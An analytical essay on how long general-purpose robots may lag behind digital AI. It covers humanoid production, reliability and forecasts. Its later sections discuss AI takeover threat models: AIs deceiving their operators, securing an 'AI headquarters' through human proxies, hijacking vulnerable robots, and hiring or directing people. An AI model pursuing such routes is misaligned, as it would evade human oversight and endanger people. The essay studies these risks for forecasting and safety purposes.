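UBTECH specialises in factory humanoids. On 12 September it opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, designed to build more than 10,000 robots a year, one every ten minutes, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 210 eight-hour shifts. The plant could make several times as many by running day and night, if UBTECH had the parts and the orders. So far the company has tested the ten-minute rate in simulation and during a short period after opening.

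In UBTECH's own factory, automatic stations drive more than 2,000 screws into the robots it makes, and autonomous forklifts and carts carry materials. The company's Cruzr robots, which have arms but roll on wheels, unload pallets, refill bins and move parts between stations. UBTECH's main product is a walking humanoid, but the company apparently finds other shapes better for much of its own factory work.

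UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year, and its humanoid business brought in 590 million yuan. That is about $96,000 per robot, nearly four times the average price of Unitree's humanoids in 2025, which was about $25,000. UBTECH's revenue includes services, so the robot itself costs less than $96,000. The company has raised its 2026 target for factory humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It has not published comparable figures for working hours, failures or output per robot.

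### Tesla's targets and results

Tesla has the largest production targets but is among the companies furthest from meeting them. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he expected several thousand Optimus humanoids to be doing useful things by the end of that year. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped no more than 500 in 2025.

On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million robots a year. It is preparing a second line in Texas, designed to make ten million a year in the long term. Musk said the Fremont line would need at least another year to reach its intended rate of 20,000 a week (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). He expects Tesla to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

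Tesla's quarterly report gave no figures for Optimus production, orders or sales, and left its capacity entry blank (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The robot has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one can hold up the line. Tesla has settled most of the design, but not the hands, which need custom gears and have to survive long use. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) also lists durability and AI among Musk's reasons for the delay.

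Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots for its own training programme, the Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks. This will be the robot's first large-scale use. Tesla gets driving data from the cars its customers drive every day, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots, so it has to build one before the robot can earn revenue. Musk also promised to release a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing things nobody had programmed. The video would be useful evidence if it covered a whole shift, including the failures.

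Musk's list of unsolved problems covers both brains and bodies, so better AI alone would apparently not make Optimus ready for customers.

### Figure, Agility and Apptronik

Figure has published more about its factory work than most of its rivals. In November 2025 it reported on 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its Figure 02 humanoid put sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. It had to place each part to within five millimetres. It loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of work, and contributed to the production of over 30,000 cars.

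Figure gave a cycle time of 84 seconds for each set of three parts, which would allow about 129 parts an hour, but the totals average 72. The robot may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line or stopped for faults. BMW required the robot to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift, without human intervention. At the average rate, a 1% error rate would mean about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift. Figure published the requirement but not how often the robot met it.

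This was production work, which Figure describes as autonomous. The work consisted of one motion at one station, the kind of task that conventional robot arms do throughout the car industry. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that humanoids at Spartanburg were still undergoing field tests in August 2026 and that experts doubt the promised gains in efficiency.

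Agility's Digit has the longest commercial record of the American humanoids. At a Georgia warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx, Digit takes plastic totes from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. Agility said in November 2025 that Digit had moved 100,000 totes there since it began commercial work in mid-2024. That would be about 35 an hour if Digit worked eight hours every weekday. The true rate was probably higher, because Digit is unlikely to have worked all those hours. Agility also has a contract to put Digit in a farm-equipment factory in Kansas in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

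GXO also plans to use Apollo, a humanoid from the Texan company Apptronik. In November 2026 the two companies announced a plan for up to 1,000 robots over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the number depends on trials that begin in 2027. The trials will test Apollo at picking goods, moving cases and totes, packing and sorting, and each use has to meet agreed targets for productivity and safety. The first deployment would follow in North America in late 2027, more than three years after the companies started working together. GXO would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them, which leaves Apptronik with more of the risk if they break down. The companies have not announced the targets or any results from earlier tests.

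Mercedes-Benz is also testing Apollo for carrying components and making simple quality checks, but keeps it away from the main assembly of its cars.

### Boston Dynamics and 1X

Boston Dynamics, which the carmaker Hyundai controls, presented the production version of its Atlas humanoid in January 2026. Atlas can lift 50 kilograms, far more than most humanoids. Hyundai plans to use it from 2028 to put parts in the right order for the assembly line, and from 2030 to assemble components. It also plans a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year. Hyundai is more cautious about dates than Tesla, possibly because Boston Dynamics has worked on legged robots for much longer and knows better how long the remaining problems will take to solve.

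Homes are harder for robots than factories, and the Californian company 1X has been open about its robot needing human help. In October 2025 it began taking orders for its NEO humanoid at $20,000, or $499 a month. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can arrange for a 1X employee to control it remotely. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot that month, an employee controlled it the whole time, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

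Such a service could still be worth buying for someone who can't do the chore, and each session gives 1X training data. But it saves little labour. If the operator needs five minutes for what the owner could do in 30 seconds, the chore takes ten times as much human work. NEO's sales will therefore be weak evidence of physical competence unless 1X also publishes the share of the robot's working time in which nobody is steering it.

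### Machines built for one job

Purpose-built machines usually have better records because their designers could leave out whatever the job didn't need. Boston Dynamics itself sells one called Stretch, a single arm with suction cups on a wheeled base that unloads boxes from trucks. The logistics company DHL said in 2025 that Stretch could unload up to 700 boxes an hour, and signed an agreement for 1,000 more. At that top speed, Stretch would unload 100,000 boxes in about 143 hours. Digit took well over a year to move as many totes, though its job was different and it had to keep pace with the machines around it.

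Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that puts goods into the crowded fabric compartments of warehouse shelves and takes them out, is a better comparison for manipulation. Its force sensors detect when it is pressing against something. Amazon said in May 2025 that Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses at roughly a worker's speed, and left the rest to people. A humanoid's legs would not help with this work, and five-fingered hands would be hard to fit between the items. Amazon has continued in this direction, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that the company now runs a 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots.

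DYNA Robotics, a Californian start-up, sells a pair of robotic arms that fold cloth at a table. In April 2025 it reported that its robot had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and had succeeded 99.4% of the time, which means about five failures. DYNA put the robot's output at 60% of a person's. That seems generous, because the robot took about 102 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would need about a minute. A 24-hour run is still a better test of reliability than a short video, and DYNA later placed robots with hotels, laundries and gyms. The success rate was for one kind of napkin at one table, and Figure's humanoid was much less reliable with unfamiliar towels in strangers' homes.

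These robots have limited versatility. Stretch needs boxes, Vulcan needs Amazon's shelves, and DYNA's arms need someone to bring the laundry. Each leaves some of the surrounding work to people, as Lee expects, but so do the humanoids currently in factories. Le Fil Robotique's summary of the field reports that no humanoid yet moves on its own between dozens of different workstations, the ability that would justify its shape.

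### Batteries, hands and wear

Batteries limit humanoids less than one might expect. Unitree gives a battery life of about two hours for the G1, Boston Dynamics four for Atlas, and Figure five for its newest model, Figure 03. Stretch, which has a heavy base to hold its battery, can run for up to 16 hours. A humanoid has to carry its battery and use energy to stay upright, so the weight of a bigger battery uses up some of the extra energy it provides.

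Figure 03 stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours and charges at two kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. With that charging time, it could work about 81% of the time, or 136 hours a week. Atlas and UBTECH's Walker S2 can replace their own batteries in about three minutes, which would nearly eliminate the time lost to charging. Factories can solve the charging problem with spare batteries, but it would matter more in places such as disaster areas or building sites without power.

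Hands are a harder problem. A hand needs many small motors, gears and cables in a space that leaves little room to make them strong, and it takes most of the impacts. Figure had a similar experience to Tesla's. The forearm, which holds the wiring and motors for the wrist and hand, was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW, and Figure redesigned it for the next model. Figure also put sensors in the fingertips that can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a small coin, but a sensitive sensor isn't necessarily durable, and the robot's control policy still has to learn how to use it.

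Makers of cheap humanoids often avoid the problem by leaving out the hands. The basic G1 costs $13,500 but comes without working fingers, so that price does not buy a robot that can do manual work.

Data on wear is scarcest. Figure reported 1,250 hours of work at BMW, which is only about seven and a half weeks of continuous use even if one robot did it all. Binder's six-week payback assumes 1,000 hours, so one of the best public records for a humanoid is barely longer than the payback time in a very favourable case. Most of the less favourable cases need the robot to last several thousand hours. UBTECH runs each new robot for more than four hours before shipping it, which catches assembly mistakes but not slow faults like the cable that worked loose in Digit's leg.

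### Whether the human shape is worth paying for

Supporters of humanoids argue that the world is built for human bodies. A humanoid can use existing stairs, shelves, carts and tools, so its owner doesn't have to install conveyors or safety cages, and it can unload a truck in the morning and pack boxes in the afternoon. One design for every job would also let makers produce millions of identical robots and share training data among them, and a humanlike body should make it easier to learn from video of people. These are good reasons to expect humanoids to be useful eventually, but most depend on a policy that can do many jobs, so they are weak reasons to buy one now.

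A humanoid today costs roughly $96,000, based on UBTECH's price per robot, which includes services. Suppose the robot works 80 hours a week at half a person's speed, replacing 40 hours of labour. If the worker earned $30 an hour, the robot would save $1,200 a week and pay for itself in 80 weeks. At $6 an hour, it would take 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, and few buyers would expect a first-generation humanoid to last that long. Both estimates leave out any supervision and repairs that UBTECH's price doesn't cover. Chinese manufacturers have the robots and the engineers close at hand, but the lower wages they pay make each robot harder to justify.

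This probably explains part of the demand from governments and theme parks, which can value a humanoid for reasons other than the wages it saves. If the price fell to $30,000, the same robot would pay for itself in 25 weeks at the higher wage and in a little over two years at the lower one. Doubling its speed would shorten that time as much as halving its price. Greater speed depends mainly on better policies and force control.

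Wheels are cheaper than legs. Galbot's S1, which is built for heavy loads, and UBTECH's Cruzr robots have two arms on a wheeled base. They can't climb stairs, but factories and shops mostly have flat floors, and a robot on wheels doesn't fall over when its power fails. Counterpoint includes Galbot's wheeled robots in its humanoid count, so some of the growth in "humanoids" is growth in robots without legs. For manual work on one floor, legs probably don't add enough to justify their cost.

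GXO has used Digit in ordinary operations for longer than almost any other company has used a humanoid, so it is in a good position to judge how well such robots work. It is planning for 1,000 robots from a second supplier, but will not commit to buying them until they pass new trials.

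## How long the lag may last

A forecast of the lag, like GXO's plan for Apollo, has three parts: the time until a robot can do the work, the time until one is reliable enough to work unsupervised, and the time needed to build and deploy enough robots.

Strictly, the lag ends after the second part, because physical competence means working without a human operator. The third part determines when robots replace much labour. The parts can overlap, since AgiBot and Tesla are already building production lines for robots that can't yet do most jobs.

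The lag also differs from the time until robots arrive. If AI reached human level at digital work in 2029 and reliable general-purpose robots arrived in 2036, the lag would be seven years, even though the robots would be about ten years away today.

### A robot that can do the work

The first part is the hardest to estimate, because robots become capable one task at a time. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain find this notable because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. But they still saw significant limits in robots' ability to do the seemingly similar job of connecting cables inside a cramped PC case.

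A broad range of physical work includes thousands of such jobs. METR notes that the date of wide automation probably depends on how fast AI improves at the last skills to be automated, so an average over all tasks could mislead. Slow progress so far also doesn't rule out a jump. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* warns of one in robotics and says AI researchers have generally been bad at predicting which abilities will come next.

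### Reliable enough to leave alone

Errors compound, as they did with the toys in Figure's trial. If each step of a job succeeds independently with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical household robot that does ten 20-step chores a day.

| Success per step | 20-step chore | 100-step job | Failed steps per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
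| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 10 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 1 every 5 days |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 1 every 50 days |

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps can look very good in a video and still fail at most chores. It could become much more reliable by correcting its mistakes. If it noticed and fixed 90% of its errors, it would finish a 20-step chore about 90% of the time. Fixing 98% of them would be as good as making 50 times fewer errors, or succeeding at 99.9% of steps on the first try. This only helps with mistakes that can be undone, such as dropping a towel, and not with ones like breaking a glass. Rivière and Denain point out that in cooking, bad timing can make a mistake impossible to undo.

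How reliable a robot must be depends on how much harm a failure does. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Somebody can refold the roughly 2,000 that failed. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a robot that carried hot soup to patients.

Digital agents also lose a lot when people demand reliability. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. METR's curve also gives a crude estimate of how long it might take to go from succeeding half the time to succeeding almost always. With the slope of 0.6 that METR found for software, the number of doublings needed to reach 99% on the same task is:

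ln(0.99 / 0.01) / 0.6 ≈ 7.7

At the current software pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that takes a little over two years. At the pace of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR put at one doubling about every 20 months, it takes nearly 13 years. Reaching 99.9% would take about three and a half years at the faster pace and 19 at the slower one.

Nobody has measured this slope for robots, but the calculation explains how two people can watch the same robot succeed at making a bed two times out of three and disagree by a decade about when it could work unsupervised.

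### Starship's delivery robots

Starship Technologies makes a delivery robot that is little more than a box on wheels. It carries meals and groceries along pavements at about four miles an hour. The company says it launched its campus service in 2018. BusinessGreen's *The delivery robots are coming* reported at the launch that Starship planned to deploy 1,000 robots that year. Eight years later it had just over 3,000, in about 300 places in eight countries, according to Starship's *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026).

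Lee saw the robots at George Mason University in Virginia around 2020 and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough. In 2026, he couldn't say exactly why they hadn't spread faster, but he suspected a combination of repairs, maintenance staff, and thin margins.

The company's own figures support the last of these. It passed 8 million deliveries in April 2025 (Starship Technologies, 2025) and 10 million a year later. Two million deliveries a year by 3,000 robots is fewer than two per robot per day. Starship says each delivery costs $3 to $4 less than one by a human courier, which adds up to $6 million to $8 million a year. The company has raised more than $280 million from investors.

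In June 2026 Starship said it would leave its American college campuses. King (2026) counted more than 60 of them in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. Starship is moving over 1,200 robots to grocery delivery. Its robots already make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, according to Starship Technologies (2026), so they can spread widely where shops and customers want them. But the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported that people in Sheffield, England, vandalised the robots during a pilot that ended by September, though the company said the trial had simply run its course.

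Starship's experience is a good guide to the third part of the lag but not to the first two, because its robots have no hands and can usually stop when they are unsure. People load and unload the food. Even with these simplifications, the company took years to find places where the robots made money. A robot that could do many jobs could find more work each day than two deliveries, but it would also have many more parts to wear out.

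### Waymo from 2009 to 2026

Waymo's history is more informative about reliability. Google began the project in 2009. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars, and in 2020 the company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. It took about six years to show that a car could carry a passenger without a human driver, and five more to make it reliable enough to sell rides in one area. Six years after that, Waymo had 4,000 cars.

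The middle period was hard for outsiders to predict. METR notes that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between human interventions since 2017, long before its cars brought in significant revenue.

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In the third quarter its cars drove 33.3 million miles there and had 201 collisions, counting even the slightest contact. That is one per 166,000 miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

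Waymo's remote staff assisted a stopped car 161,824 times in the quarter, or once every 206 miles, about 800 times as often as the cars hit anything. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a car would need help about once every ten hours. A household robot that needed help that rarely would be very useful, and one person could look after many. A robot may therefore be reliable enough to leave alone if it can detect when it is stuck and wait safely for help, even if it still gets stuck sometimes.

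Waymo has also had trouble positioning its cars where riders need them. Rides in California fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, while miles driven rose 18%, and the cars drove 47.9% of those miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand over the summer, that some of the driving may have been preparation for new territory, and that a pause of more than two months in freeway driving may have left the cars badly distributed.

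Waymo is expanding anyway, and plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, DiMauro (2026) first reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. The plan includes 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026), and Waymo has borrowed $5 billion to pay for the expansion. Growing fivefold in about 14 months means doubling every six months, much faster than the fleet's history would suggest. Few companies could afford to get this far. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

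Waymo's cars, like general-purpose manipulation robots, face many rare situations and need remote helpers. But a driving error can kill someone, so Waymo had to be extremely reliable before it could sell anything, whereas a laundry robot can earn money and collect data while it still makes mistakes. Waymo also started before deep learning had transformed computer vision, so a company starting today has much better tools. On the other hand, driving is one skill, and a car succeeds by avoiding contact with things, while a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on. Waymo took eleven years to go from first experiments to public service, which is probably too long an estimate for a single manipulation task today but could easily be too short for thousands of tasks.

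### Building enough robots

Suppose makers produce 40,000 humanoids in 2026, which is slightly low given current shipments. If output doubles every d years, then after t years it will be:

N(t) = 40,000 × 2^(t/d)

If output doubles every year, it passes 10 million a year after eight years, around the end of 2034, and 100 million a year after a little over eleven years. Other growth rates give very different dates.

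| Time for output to double | Years to 10 million a year | Years to 100 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 4 | 5.6 |
| 1 year | 8 | 11.3 |
| 2 years | 16 | 23 |
| 6 years | 48 | 68 |

Humanoid shipments have recently grown at about the rate in the top row, and the world's stock of all robots at the rate in the bottom row. Binder and others expect an automated economy to achieve roughly yearly doubling, but here human workers would have to achieve it. The number of robots in use would be larger than yearly output, because by the time factories made 10 million a year, they would have made about 20 million in total.

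A lack of useful work is most likely to end the exponential growth, because shows, research and data collection will not absorb millions of robots. With continued doubling, the number would rise from 40,000 to 500,000 in less than four years. Denain and Rivière expect a shortage of precision gears at 500,000 with today's production capacity. Investors could also lose patience before the robots are good enough, and officials could restrict robots near the public.

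Growth in humanoid production could also speed up. Reaching Denain and Rivière's figure of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would require production to double every six or seven months from now. Carmakers could convert existing plants, as they did in wartime, and capable robots could eventually staff the factories.

### Comparing the forecasts

The forecasts below concern different events, so their dates are not directly comparable.

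| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |
| Lee | 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable robots | 10–20 years after a working prototype |
| Brooks | Dexterous hands generally available | Hopes for 2040 |
| Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million humanoids made per year | End of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 |
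| Musk | Optimus deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 |

Surveys of experts give an even wider range. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year difference suggests that most respondents had no firm estimate. The survey also predates almost all the robot results of the past three years.

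Manufacturing can't account for most of Lee's median of 50 years. Cotra asked him to imagine robots with bodies as good as a person's, with output doubling each year from 1,000. At that rate, makers would produce 100 million a year after 16.6 years and a billion a year after about 20, which is the slow end of Lee's own range. Roughly 30 to 40 of the 50 years must therefore come from first developing a robot with human abilities and durability, and from the scattered jobs that he expects to need people for longest.

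Cotra's forecast depends on robots being limited by their software rather than their bodies. Yearly doubling from 40,000 would produce about 80 million humanoids within ten years, and she thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If better software could make those humanoids useful, there would be enough of them. If Lee is right that the bodies are inadequate, most of them would not count toward the millions needed, and growth would have to start again from a new design. Cotra's forecast also includes routes without humanoids, such as very intelligent AI inventing small self-copying machines with biological parts, so her probability is higher than it would be for robots alone.

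Cotra has said she would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. The progress from π0.5 to π0.7 suggests that it has not stagnated so far. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments are now known to have grown at least 3.7-fold in a year. This should shorten his estimate, but probably not by much, because he was thinking of robots that do people's work, and most of the humanoids shipped do not.

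Past predictions have been wrong in both directions. Companies have usually been too optimistic about deployment, as Starship apparently was in 2018 and Musk was about Optimus in 2025. Outside experts have sometimes been too pessimistic about what robots could learn, as Holson admitted to Scientific American after robots completed most of his tasks. This record is small and selective, but it gives some reason to expect the first part of the lag to be shorter than sceptics think and the third to be longer than companies promise.

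### Whether the gap is closing

Robots are approaching human performance on some narrow jobs, such as stowing goods in Amazon's warehouses, while digital agents are improving faster. Whether the gap is growing depends on the measure. If the length of tasks that digital agents can complete doubles every few months and robots improve more slowly, the ratio between them grows every year. The lag, however, is the time between AI reaching human level at digital work and robots reaching it at physical work. Once AI has reached human level at digital work, further digital progress cannot lengthen the lag, but it can shorten it if better AI helps engineers build robots or helps robots plan.

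Anthropic found some evidence of the second kind of help when it had language models supervise a policy that controlled a robot arm. With earlier models supervising, the policy lost most of its performance. The best current models avoid most of that loss because they are better at recognising when a proposed action will fail. These models are mainly products of digital progress, so robots are gaining something from that progress without new robot data. However, the policy still works slightly better unsupervised on tasks it can already do.

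METR's 2025 comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of the relative speed of progress, but it provides little evidence about robots that handle objects. For driving, METR converted the distance between human interventions into time, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. Tesla's drivers may have used the software mostly where they expected it to work, which would make it look better than it was. METR also prepared data for RLBench, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, using the length of the demonstrations as the human time for 18 tasks, but its discussion of the results gives no horizon or growth rate for those tasks.

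METR expected time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It compared too few skills with short horizons to tell whether such skills tend to catch up or stagnate.

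## Harm that AI could do through people and existing machines

A long lag would be little comfort if AI could do enough damage without capable robots. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argued that it could in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that many AI systems with human-like research and planning skills have coordinated to overthrow humanity, and considers whether they would succeed, leaving aside why they might try.

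The argument rests mainly on numbers. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer could run many copies as soon as training ended. If training takes C operations and one copy needs r operations a second, the same amount of computation would run this many copies for a year:

N = C / (31.5 million × r)

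The 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. Using earlier estimates by Cotra, Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If r is 10^15, the middle of Erdil's range for the brain, 300 million copies correspond to a training run of about 10^31 operations. A run of 10^27 operations would correspond to only about 30,000 copies. The size of the first population is therefore very uncertain, but the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation.

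Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and have only an internet connection. He thinks such a population would worry anyone, so the AIs' lack of bodies should not be reassuring. The comparison leaves out an important difference, that people on Earth could unplug the AIs' servers.

He answers that the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run safely. Human allies could rent the building and servers, so that everything officially belonged to people. Or the AIs could deceive the company running them about what its machines were doing. From there, they could recruit more people and develop weapons until attacking them became too costly, as attacking many small countries is. Karnofsky calls the details speculative. Current models also fall well short of his premise, since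 none that Epoch AI tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Nearly every route he describes at some point requires people to rent, sign, build or carry something. His argument therefore shows that AI could be dangerous without robots only if it could get enough people to do these things, or manage without those people.

### Harm that stays in software

An AI would not need a body to empty bank accounts, falsify records or disable the computers of hospitals and power companies. People could die if those services failed for long. The lag in robotics gives no protection against such an attack, but it does help with recovery, because engineers can disconnect and replace machines and run some services by hand, and an AI without a body can't physically stop them.

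Karnofsky suggests that AIs might infiltrate computer systems so thoroughly that they could disable or control most of the world's equipment. But the AIs would depend on the same power stations and chip factories as everyone else, and on the people who keep those running. Damaging software could be catastrophic, but on its own it would be a poor way to gain lasting control.

### Robots that outsiders can take over

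An AI that could control existing machines could do more in the physical world. Karnofsky mentions robots, drones and other military equipment, some of which AI might already be operating with the owners' approval. Most of the published findings on humanoids concern Unitree's robots, which are cheap and common in laboratories.

In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undisclosed remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dogs. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. Makris could not say whether Unitree had intended surveillance or just been careless.

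That September the two researchers disclosed a flaw that gave a nearby attacker complete control of newer models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, one compromised robot could take over others within wireless range without human help. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* describes how researchers at a security contest in Shanghai later showed robots spreading an attack this way. According to heise's *39C3*, a report from a German hacker conference, another team took control of a G1 by radio, and Unitree said it could fix that weakness only in its next generation of hardware.

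Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sent data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without telling its owner. They suspected it could also send sound and video, but could not confirm this. They also ran an AI agent on the robot, which looked for weaknesses in Unitree's servers and prepared attacks that the researchers did not let it carry out. They still called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot-security company, which benefits from such concerns, but other teams have also found serious flaws. Security varies considerably between makers, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) notes that people in the field widely treat Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, as a benchmark.

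In all these cases, researchers were demonstrating a flaw. A real attacker would gain control of the hardware but no new skills, since a hijacked robot can do only what the policy controlling it can do. Unitree ships thousands of humanoids a year, but many are small, and the basic G1 has a short battery life and no working fingers. A hijacked fleet could spy on laboratories, injure people and break things until its owners switched it off or the batteries ran down. But it could not run a factory or defend a data centre for long.

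The lag therefore limits this route today, but the same flaw would be far more serious in millions of dexterous humanoids. Karnofsky imagines AIs working with people, some of them unwitting, to build robots with backdoors. Cars, drones and industrial machines can already do a lot of damage without dexterity, so they are probably the greater danger for now.

### People for hire

An AI agent can also pay someone to act for it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents advertise tasks and hire people to do them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions that an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

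RentAHuman has far more workers than jobs. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. These offered 12,049 places, because one listing can ask for hundreds of workers. Requesters had filled either 0.8% or 2.4% of the places, depending on which of the study's figures is used. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) gives a reporter's account of trying to earn money there.

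Software had posted 99 of the 303 listings through channels meant for programs. People can use the same channels, so this doesn't prove that an AI chose the tasks. The count would also miss an agent that used the ordinary website. One automated system posted seven requests for people to phone a public library and apparently processed their answers without human review.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings at the end of May. Only 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, under 20 displayed names, and nobody outside the site can check the labels. About half of the tasks required some action in the physical world, and requesters had already cancelled more than half of the listings. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

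The site's founder told a reporter that people still posted most of the listings in October. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a job in Budapest in which an artist paid someone $70 to hold a sign that said an AI had hired them. In Porto, someone accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and record a video, with no reason given in the advertisement.

AI agents have hired people for physical tasks, but only on a very small scale, and nobody in these accounts was physically harmed. The Porto job does show that at least one person will perform an unexplained act in public for the price of lunch.

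Mehta and Deshkumar identified six kinds of abuse in the listings, including requests to create fake accounts and to impersonate someone in job interviews. One listing asked a worker to find a particular person in San Francisco and approach them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns that no one can say how common such abuse is until researchers study other sites over longer periods.

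### An AI as manager

AI can also direct employees. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a leased shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Another of the company's agents advertised for a barista for a café in Stockholm, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers, according to Fortune (2026).

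Neither agent manages well. One of Luna's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but stopped applying it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, an employee said the job was the easiest he had ever had. The café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Luna runs on an older model than the best now available, so some of these failures may soon disappear.

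Andon Labs legally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. People at the company reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal. The experiment shows that AI can already recruit and instruct staff, but Luna's authority over the workers came from the company.

### How many people it would take

Cotra discussed with Lee a larger version of the manager with cameras and a phone line. She asked when an AI population might survive with about a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, each wearing a head camera and taking the AI's instructions through an earpiece. The AI would supply the expertise, so the workers would not have to be chip engineers. She thought weaker milestones like this would matter more to policymakers than complete independence from people.

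Lee agreed that, given willing people, an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he thought it would need tens of millions of willing people. He didn't think people would put up with it, and he hoped they wouldn't.

Cotra and Lee roughly agree about the present, since Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. She wants researchers to track how that number falls. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a few people who were coerced or willingly changed sides could make a takeover possible.

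Lee's objection about numbers is strong if an AI has to sustain itself after a break with the rest of humanity, but much weaker while ordinary life continues. Miners and power engineers are already paid to do the work that AI depends on, so an AI planning a takeover would not need to recruit them. It would need only enough helpers to carry out the plan, which could be far fewer people.

His doubt about people's willingness also depends on what they think they are accepting. They might well resist being governed by an AI but still accept a job in which one told them what to carry. Warehouse workers have long worn headsets that direct them from shelf to shelf, and couriers follow instructions from an app. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI guidance to raise manual workers' output, which would make such guidance more common.

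### Refusal, leaks and mistakes

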